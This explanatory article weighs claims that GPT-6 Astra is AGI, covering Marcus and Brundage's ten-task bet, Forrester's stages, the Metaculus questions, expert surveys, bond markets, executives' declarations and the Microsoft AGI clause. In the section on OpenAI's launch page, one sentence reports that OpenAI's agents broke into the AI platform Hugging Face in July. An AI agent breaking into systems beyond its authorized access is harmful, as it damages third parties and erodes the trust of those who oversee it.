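Task 4 has the best evidence from an outside tester. In ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, Astra usually needed fewer moves than the median successful human. The bet's generous cost limit would presumably also allow the adapter that raised Astra's score to 99.9%. But the task covers "almost any" new video game, and ARC Prize's games are small grids that change only when the player moves. A judge would want to see Astra play a game that keeps moving while Astra thinks, and the Center for AI Safety found that models could not test fast games, among other things.

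Task 10 has come closest to being completed since the bet began. According to AGI Society, OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify the Navier–Stokes proof. The task originally required "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage eased it to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, whose proofs rely on theorems already in libraries of formal mathematics or can be traced back to them with a little more reading. The AI must get all 20 right. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers has only a 36% chance of doing so (0.95²⁰), and one that succeeds on 99% has an 82% chance. One long proof, written by another system at the same company, is little evidence of a success rate that high.

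The hard part of the novel task is doing it "reliably". GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and forecasters on Metaculus gave a 99% chance that AI would do a version of this task before 2030. The film task is harder because it also tests how well a model follows video, where GPT-5 lost points. Knowing when to laugh would be even harder to score. When a commenter asked what an AI should say about films with disputed endings, Marcus replied that he would accept "hard to say, here are some considerations in each direction".

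Biographies and legal briefs must not contain invented facts. If an obituary contains 50 checkable facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, only about 61% of its obituaries will be free of errors. The bet forbids any invented case in a brief but only "obvious" inventions in obituaries. An amendment requires obituaries to match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality, a standard few ordinary adults could reach. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra invented facts less often than its predecessor. Live Science quotes an executive at Harvey, a legal AI company and OpenAI customer, who likened Astra's approach to legal work to that of "a discerning lawyer". His remark came from OpenAI's announcement and includes no count of invented cases.

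Task 6 has a stricter standard than most human programmers meet. Astra's 57.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 suggests that it isn't close to reliable on hard software tasks, although that test doesn't involve writing long programs from a plain description. One reader of Marcus and Brundage pointed out that line count is a poor measure of difficulty, since 10,000 lines of an operating system kernel are far harder to write than 10,000 lines of a blogging website.

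There is little basis for judging the books and screenplays. Another reader suggested mixing an AI's text with prize-winning ones and asking judges to pick it out. That would measure whether the text passes for human, which a dull book can do. A third reader noticed that the terms don't specify how often a system has to succeed. If a person has to find the one good screenplay among a thousand attempts, that person has done some of the work.

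The Navier–Stokes proof is the obvious candidate for task 9. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but judges with broad discretion could treat the proof as equivalent in rank. They would still have to decide whether it is "paradigm-shifting", since mathematicians have so far found little in it that they can reuse, and whether people were sufficiently uninvolved, since OpenAI chose the problem. AGI Society adds that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. The proof could therefore help Brundage win, because the bet concerns AI systems in general, but it is not evidence about Astra.

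On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. By that count, his forecast that no system would manage more than four by the end of 2025 was easily correct. Three days later, responding to Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived, he estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to the Spanish-language site Diario TI. Tasks 4 and 10 are the most likely. Marcus had no early access to the model, called his first reaction "VERY tentative", and is a party to the bet, not a judge. Even if the true number is three or four, it is still well short of eight.

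### Whether the list describes superintelligence

A reader made the standard objection to the bet in a comment under the original post, arguing that few people can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so an AI that did so would be well beyond AGI. The research firm Forrester revived the argument in September 2026. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of helping Hendrycks and colleagues write a definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

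Forrester has the order of events wrong. Marcus published the ten tasks in December 2024, ten months before that definition, so he was reusing an older list. Roytburg (2026) makes a similar mistake in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* by presenting the list as a way to make the definition's "well-educated adult" concrete. The list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult can do.

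The critics are right about the difficulty, and their case is stronger than they say. An AI that completed every task except 7, 8 and 9 would score seven. To reach eight, it would have to produce a great book, screenplay or discovery, which most people could not do in a lifetime.

That condition is reasonable for Marcus and Brundage's purpose, because they claimed only that eight successes would be strong evidence that an AI was general, not that fewer would show it wasn't. Marcus can therefore use the list to show that Astra lacks strong evidence in its favour, but not that it falls short of AGI. The four tasks for ordinary adults are better suited to showing that it falls short. If Astra meets at most two of the ten, it misses at least two of those four, though in some cases only because nobody has tested it properly.

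In August 2025, Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools, and it expected AGI to arrive in four stages. It later judged that Astra can build tools, that it can learn but loses what it has learned at the end of each session, and that collaboration is "the thin leg". It concluded that Astra has reached the first stage, "competent AGI".

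This is a fair use of criteria set in advance, but setting criteria in advance doesn't make them a good test for AGI, whether the threshold is low like Forrester's or high like Marcus's. Forrester's first stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is close to the opposite of autonomy across domains. A system can therefore reach the first stage of AGI without meeting Forrester's definition of AGI. Forrester also wrote the criteria, did the scoring and sells the full report.

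### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus hosts two long-running questions about AGI, and people often quote their medians as if they were forecasts of the same event. Each defines its system by four conditions, which a single program must meet:

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a text-only Turing test of the kind the Loebner Prize used for its silver medal | pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
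| Knowledge or language | 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad exam called MMLU |
| Mathematics or code | a 75th-percentile score on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on the interview-level problems of APPS, a programming benchmark |
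| Action | explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, with a robot body |

Models have largely reached the test scores in the left column. The condition about training data is awkward because a company that trains on most of the public web has almost certainly included more than ten SAT exams. A strict reader could therefore disqualify every leading model for a reason unrelated to its ability. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a more meaningful test, because a player can go a long time without any reward and has to react in real time. Astra's success at ARC Prize's games makes it look achievable, but OpenAI has little reason to spend money on a game from 1984.

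In the right column, the clearest gap is the scale model, which requires a robot with good hands. The conversation is another gap. Jones and Bergen's judges were ordinary participants who had five minutes and typed only text, whereas the judges in this question have two hours and are instructed to try to expose the machine.

In late July 2026, about six weeks before Astra's launch, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weak version (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the strong one (about 1,900). The four-year difference comes from the questions' different requirements, probably mostly the robot. The 2032 date is therefore not a forecast of AGI under definitions that exclude physical skills, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

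### Surveys of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of computer scientists, AI company employees, economists and policy specialists, along with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. In April and May 2026 it asked them how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put the probability at 80%. If most panellists do agree by then, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

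The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and articles that omit this condition make the experts sound more confident than they were. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance overall of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The question also asks when a panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so the date includes the time needed to persuade doubters.

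In October 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When AI Impacts asked the same question a year earlier, the date was 2060, and it has since put the date at 2042.

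Such large revisions suggest that nobody should rely much on any single year. The wording of the question matters even more. AI Impacts asked some of the 2023 participants when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every *task*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The participants were evidently reacting to a phrase rather than calculating a date from a model of progress, and "every occupation" seems to bring to mind surgeons and plumbers in a way that "every task" does not.

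### What bond markets imply

Investors also make an implicit forecast, with far more money at stake than Brundage. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Roytburg interviewed, thinks it would show up in the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders demand a higher return. As a rule of thumb, Halperin says, an extra percentage point of economic growth adds roughly a point to real rates. If investors expected the 5% or 10% growth that some AI executives talk about, real rates would be near 10%.

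Real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only part of that to spending on AI. He cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin takes this as a sign that the releases disappointed investors. But he told Roytburg that fear of AI risks could also lower yields by driving investors out of shares and into Treasuries.

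Interest rates are at best evidence about growth. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect even very capable systems to take decades to change the economy, would predict low rates whether or not Astra is AGI. Halperin bases his own view that Astra isn't AGI on a task he gave GPT-5.6. It moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify as he asked, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours".

### Why "now" and "2050" can both be sincere

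Most of the gap between Brockman's AGI era and the experts' 2050 forecast comes from the word "every" in the experts' question. Suppose that AI overtakes good professionals in one occupation in 2024, in half of all occupations by 2032, and in the last one in 2050. Someone who counts AI as AGI once it can do skilled work would say 2024, someone who requires it to do most work would say 2032, and the Forecasting Research Institute's question would resolve in 2050. People could therefore agree on all the facts and still give different dates for AGI. These dates move further apart as models' abilities become more uneven across occupations.

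Differences in definition don't explain the whole gap between the forecasts, though. AI Impacts' question is harder than the institute's in most respects, because it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. If the two groups agreed about the technology, AI Impacts' date should be later, but it is eight years earlier. Some of the gap may come from the institute's requirement that most panellists agree, and some from the choice of participants, since AI Impacts surveys only AI researchers. The rest is real disagreement about how hard the last tasks will be.

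All but the newest of these forecasts predate the most striking results. The 2023 survey came before the first reasoning models, and both the institute's panel and the July Metaculus medians came before Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof. Anyone who thinks those results brought AGI much closer can expect earlier dates when the same people answer the same questions again. With the wording unchanged, a shift would show that the experts had changed their minds about the technology, which a new definition from Forrester or Huang can't show.

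## Declarations by executives

Executives who announce AGI choose their own words, unlike forecasters, who answer questions that others have worded. They usually make the announcement on a podcast, on social media or at a product briefing, and most don't define the term. Their statements are a kind of testimony, which is stronger evidence when the speaker has seen something others haven't and weaker evidence when the speaker gains from being believed.

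| Date | Speaker and office that day | Words | Definition | Evidence offered | Retraction or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | "AGI has been achieved internally" | none | none | called it a joke within hours |
| 6 December 2024 | Vahid Kazemi, technical staff, OpenAI | "In my opinion we have already achieved AGI" | "better than most humans at most tasks" | OpenAI's model o1 | not "better than any human at any task" |
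| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | "I think we've achieved AGI" | an AI that can build a company worth $1 billion | short-lived hits of the early internet | "zero percent" chance of agents building Nvidia |
| shortly before 3 September 2026 | Altman, same office | AGI is "sort of" here | none; "irrelevant marketing term" | what "many people" would say of current models | "close, at least" |
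| 3 September 2026 | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | "Welcome to the AGI era" | none specific | GPT-6 Astra's computer use and test scores | left the verdict to users |
| 6 September 2026 | Huang, same office | "AGI has arrived" | none | Astra and the chips that trained it | none known |

### OpenAI before Astra

Altman first declared that AGI had been "achieved internally" on 26 September 2023, in a comment on r/singularity, a Reddit forum. He was repeating a line that someone using the name Jimmy Apples had posted eight days earlier, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss says he's created human-level AI, then says he's 'just memeing'* notes that OpenAI had announced hours before the comment that ChatGPT would be able to "see, hear and speak". Altman soon edited the comment to add that "when AGI is achieved it will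 not be announced with a Reddit comment", according to DailyAI.

People took the joke seriously because of the word "internally", since nobody outside OpenAI could check what it had in its laboratory. The Algorithmic Bridge first wrote that the claim was untrue, then admitted that outsiders didn't really know, partly because the company had become so secretive. Similar rumours spread in January 2025, and this time Altman told fans to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

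Kazemi was serious when he claimed that OpenAI had already achieved AGI. He posted the claim the day after the company made o1, its first reasoning model, generally available, and Windows Central and other outlets covered it. He was talking about models that anyone could pay to use, although the headline of Firstpost's *OpenAI employee claims they have already achieved AGI, keeping it under wraps* (2024) suggested a secret. He was also unusual in giving a threshold, which Windows Central quotes as "better than most humans at most tasks".

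Kazemi's standard is low, because most humans have never practised most tasks. A model can write a better contract than most people and still be worse than any lawyer. The standard is close to the "Emerging AGI" rating that Morris and colleagues had given ChatGPT a year earlier, so Kazemi's claim may be true but add little to theirs.

*Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) quotes more of his reasoning. He answered the claim that language models can only follow a recipe by saying that nobody can explain what a trillion-parameter network can learn, and that the scientific method is itself a recipe: "observe, hypothesize, and verify". That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks such models could never do science, but it doesn't show that o1 could. GPT-5, released eight months later, scored only 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

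Altman's later statements are less clear. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*, 2026). He went further in a Forbes profile, saying "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine, "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and said that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports both the Forbes claim and the clarification. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, disagreed with the initial Forbes remark, saying "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI" (*Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress*).

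On another occasion Altman suggested settling the matter by agreement. Windows Central quotes his proposal that everyone accept that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", followed by "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He regretted that the field had never defined AGI and offered a definition of superintelligence instead: a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a large laboratory than any person could, even a person with AI's help. This definition at least specifies the jobs and the people to compare the system with. His remark about AGI proposes how to use a word, so no finding about a model could contradict it.

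By the time of the *Sources* podcast, a few days before Astra's launch, Altman was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Information Age reports that he also said it was "sort of" here, and that many people would look at current models and say "Okay, it's there". When asked, he said that declaring AGI would have no significance. Taken in order, these statements don't show whether the models had changed or only his use of the word.

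### Huang and the billion-dollar company

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman asked Huang about an AI system that can "essentially do your job", meaning it could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. It would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them, and manage a team of agents and people. Fridman called this a "ridiculous definition perhaps" and asked whether such a system was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away. Huang said it was now.

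Fridman then asked whether an AI could run such a company. Huang thought it possible if the company didn't have to last: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an agent writing a simple app that a few billion people use for 50 cents each and that goes out of business soon afterwards. Two billion users at that price would bring in $1 billion. The agent would run on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. Huang said many websites of the internet boom were no more sophisticated than what such an agent could write today, though he couldn't have predicted which would succeed.

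That last remark is a problem for his claim, because success that nobody can predict is partly luck, and luck gets easier to find with more attempts. Suppose that any one agent's app has a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a brief billion-dollar hit (an invented figure), and that 100,000 agents each launch one. The chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100,000 ≈ 99.3%.

At least one of the 100,000 agents would almost certainly pass the test, even though all of them are equally capable. A researcher would also count the failures and report a success rate of about 0.005%.

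Huang also left out the part of the question about running a successful company. He later told Fridman that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent". Fridman's definition began with an AI that could do Huang's job, so by Huang's own estimate, AI did not meet that part of the definition.

Kahn points out that the test is more specific than most definitions of AGI and also narrower, since a successful business may not need the whole range of human cognitive skills. Hendrycks and colleagues would still score the app-writing agent zero on memory storage if it forgot its customers overnight. ARC Prize would ask how much practice it had needed. Burnell and colleagues would give the same task to a representative sample of adults, and nearly all would fail, since hardly anybody founds a billion-dollar company. OpenAI's Charter is closest to this test because it also measures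 AGI by economic results, but it requires a system to outperform people at *most* valuable work, and building one viral app is a small part of that. The test is too hard to be a requirement for humanlike intelligence as Fridman worded it, but a lucky program could pass it under Huang's reading.

On Nvidia's earnings call in August, Huang called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot (2026). Researchers call AI that is limited to certain tasks narrow, not general. Huang said what mattered was that AI was already productive and that more computing power would bring more profit.

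### Brockman's briefing and OpenAI's launch page

Brockman's plainest claim about AGI on 3 September was "For me personally, I do think we're there", quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). He also predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. The prediction is about what people will come to call AGI, so it could come true without any change in what Astra can do.

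His main evidence was Astra's control of a computer. According to Information Age, he said that Astra could handle spreadsheets, forms and web pages, "often at superhuman speed". Speed is an advantage mainly on tasks that Astra finishes, and OpenAI's launch post does not give the number of computer-use tasks it completed in full.

It is also unclear which definition Brockman had in mind. AGI Society reviewed his remarks and Huang's a week after the launch and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says that Brockman used the phrase "systems generally smarter than humans". The article attributes the phrase to the Charter, but the Charter has the stricter wording about valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked of the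 looser phrase, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman agreed that the definition of AGI was still unsettled. He praised Alan Turing for sidestepping a similar problem in 1950 by replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test it could pass or fail. But Turing's test doesn't distinguish Astra from earlier models, since GPT-4.5 had already passed a five-minute version in 2025, and Brockman didn't propose another test.

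OpenAI was more careful in writing. Its launch page called Astra the company's most intelligent and aligned model and described advances in software engineering, science and professional work, but did not call it AGI. Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans* that the term appears there only in the name of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's official account also avoided the word. OpenAI hasn't given a reason, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which may have made it reluctant to publish a claim it couldn't define.

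According to the launch material, Astra "waits for your input" when a task reaches a consequential decision, which fits badly with the Charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous". Waiting is sensible in a product, and OpenAI had good reason to be careful after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It would count against Astra's ability if OpenAI doesn't trust Astra to make such decisions, but not if OpenAI has simply chosen not to let it.

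Goldstuck thought OpenAI should have put Astra on a screen to answer reporters' questions. Reporters change direction when an answer raises a new question, and Astra would have had to notice when it didn't know enough to reply. The demonstration would have tested skills that benchmarks mostly leave out, but it would have lasted an hour at most, and OpenAI would have chosen the briefing notes.

### "AGI has arrived"

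Three days later Huang removed the qualifications in a reply on X to Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang congratulated OpenAI, said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and added that another 400,000 would come online next. Roytburg reports that Huang had deleted an earlier post giving the number as 300,000.

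The number of chips shows how much OpenAI spent on training Astra, but not what the model learned. The size of the training run isn't evidence of AGI, because training on the same chips could also produce a failed model.

Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester quotes him calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". His objection is partly about who decides whether AGI has been achieved. No regulator or scientific body certifies AGI, so when ten million people read a famous executive's confident statement overnight, they can mistake it for a finding that nobody has made. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, since Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells the chips that run its models. The Next Web, which gives the figure, notes that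 this doesn't make the claim false.

Some people trusted Huang for similar reasons. One cryptocurrency chief executive called him the "most credible referee". Huang supplies most of the leading laboratories and probably hears about their plans early. But he didn't build Astra, and an ordinary reader of OpenAI's launch page could have written everything in his post, except perhaps the delivery schedule.

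### What insiders know

Brockman is a better witness than Huang because people at OpenAI use a model long before the public does, can find out what it was trained on, and have seen how it behaves outside prepared demonstrations. They also had a system more capable than Astra, and that system produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Critics who have only the published scores may underestimate what is already possible.

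Insiders know more than outsiders about their models, but the declarations contain few facts about them. Brockman could have disclosed the number of games like ARC Prize's that Astra had practised on, or how often it finishes a day's work at OpenAI without human intervention. These figures would have been useful to people with very different definitions of AGI. Insiders have no similar advantage in deciding which definition is right.

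Executives also disagree with each other. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. The two messages are compatible, since a person who believed that AGI had arrived could have excellent reasons to slow down, but The Next Web treats them as opposites.

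Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, contradicts Huang and Brockman. In October he said AGI was still two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In April he had said that AGI still required continuous learning from experience, better memory, and reasoning without elementary mistakes. Hassabis has interests of his own, because calling a rival's model AGI would concede the race, and he has admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention. His estimate has also changed quickly, from five to ten years in December 2025 to around 2030 in May. Still, outsiders can check his list of missing abilities, and the first two match the zero for memory storage that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5.

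In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, claimed that the remaining gaps before models greatly surpass humanity in every field "are no longer intelligence". Wang listed the gaps as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (Raj 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). He wrote this just after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof.

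Wang reasoned that this problem demands far more intellect than ordinary work, so a model that can solve it must have more than enough intellect for that work. His inference from mathematics to other work is weak, since models that win olympiad medals have also failed at bathroom designs that a freelancer would finish in a day or two. The gaps he lists also weaken his argument, because under ARC Prize's definition a model that struggles to pick up know-how lacks intelligence.

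Altman had also moved on to larger claims. On 1 December he told an Amazon Web Services conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). This was a forecast about unreleased products, made to likely customers.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

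For nearly seven years, a declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's newest technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement through the companies' announcements. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI agreed to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to it. According to reports at the time, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived. The only published definition of AGI was in OpenAI's Charter, and it is hard to apply in a dispute between two companies.

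The 2023 agreement, under which Microsoft invested a further $10 billion, set a more concrete threshold. Neither company published it, but The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would be reached once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion. According to Kahn's account of what OpenAI told investors, the company took in about $13 billion in 2025 and burned through $8 billion.

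The threshold makes more sense as a contract term than as a definition of AGI. It protected Microsoft from losing the technology before the technology could repay its investors. But a system with no lasting memory could meet the threshold if enough businesses paid for it, and a system that could do every job might not if competition kept prices low. The economist Basil Halperin raised the second possibility with Roytburg when he compared OpenAI and Anthropic to Uber and Lyft.

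In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) said that it would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI said that Microsoft's exclusive rights, including those to sell access to OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud service, would also last until then. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcements Willison quotes do not include the standard the panel would have applied.

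The companies reaffirmed the definition in February 2026 and dropped the whole arrangement on 27 April. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone.

While the AGI clause lasted, OpenAI could free itself of obligations by declaring AGI, and Microsoft would lose by it, so Altman's enthusiasm and Nadella's doubts both came from interested parties. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era after April, his remark had no effect on the contract. It would have had none under the 2025 terms either, because a personal opinion at a briefing is not a formal declaration. A formal declaration under those terms would have required independent experts to examine a model and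 decide whether it was AGI, which the companies no longer need anyone to do.

### How markets reacted

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, accepted Altman's description of AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". But he told Information Age that AGI was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which he thinks has to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

Share prices after Huang's post were a rough test of whether traders cared. On Tuesday, when US markets reopened after Labor Day, CoreWeave, a data-centre company with heavy debts, rose 15%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%. Nvidia fell 2%. Roytburg concluded that investors either didn't believe Huang or had already priced in AGI.

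Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought the market was responding to Astra itself. The companies that depend most on OpenAI had risen, and Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year. He thought Nvidia had become "too big to grow", and that traders were selling its shares to buy others such as CoreWeave. Huang had also announced 400,000 more chips in the same post, which is good news for data-centre companies whether or not Astra is AGI. One day's prices aren't enough to separate these explanations. The effect of Huang's podcast remark in March is easier to isolate because the remark didn't accompany a new model. Nvidia's shares fell 0.3%, too small a change to mean anything.

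A fall in Nvidia's share price wouldn't show that Huang was wrong, either. Halperin told Roytburg that real AGI could push the shares down by raising interest rates, since higher rates make future profits worth less today. At 3% interest, $100 of profit ten years from now is worth about $74 today, and at 10% it is worth about $39. The shares would lose value unless AGI raised the company's expected profits enough to compensate.

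Roytburg also asked whether Astra could pass the test that Huang had accepted in March and left out of his September post. Luria said it could in theory, but that "it's a hypothetical" until somebody builds a billion-dollar business alone with an AI model, or an agent builds one by itself.
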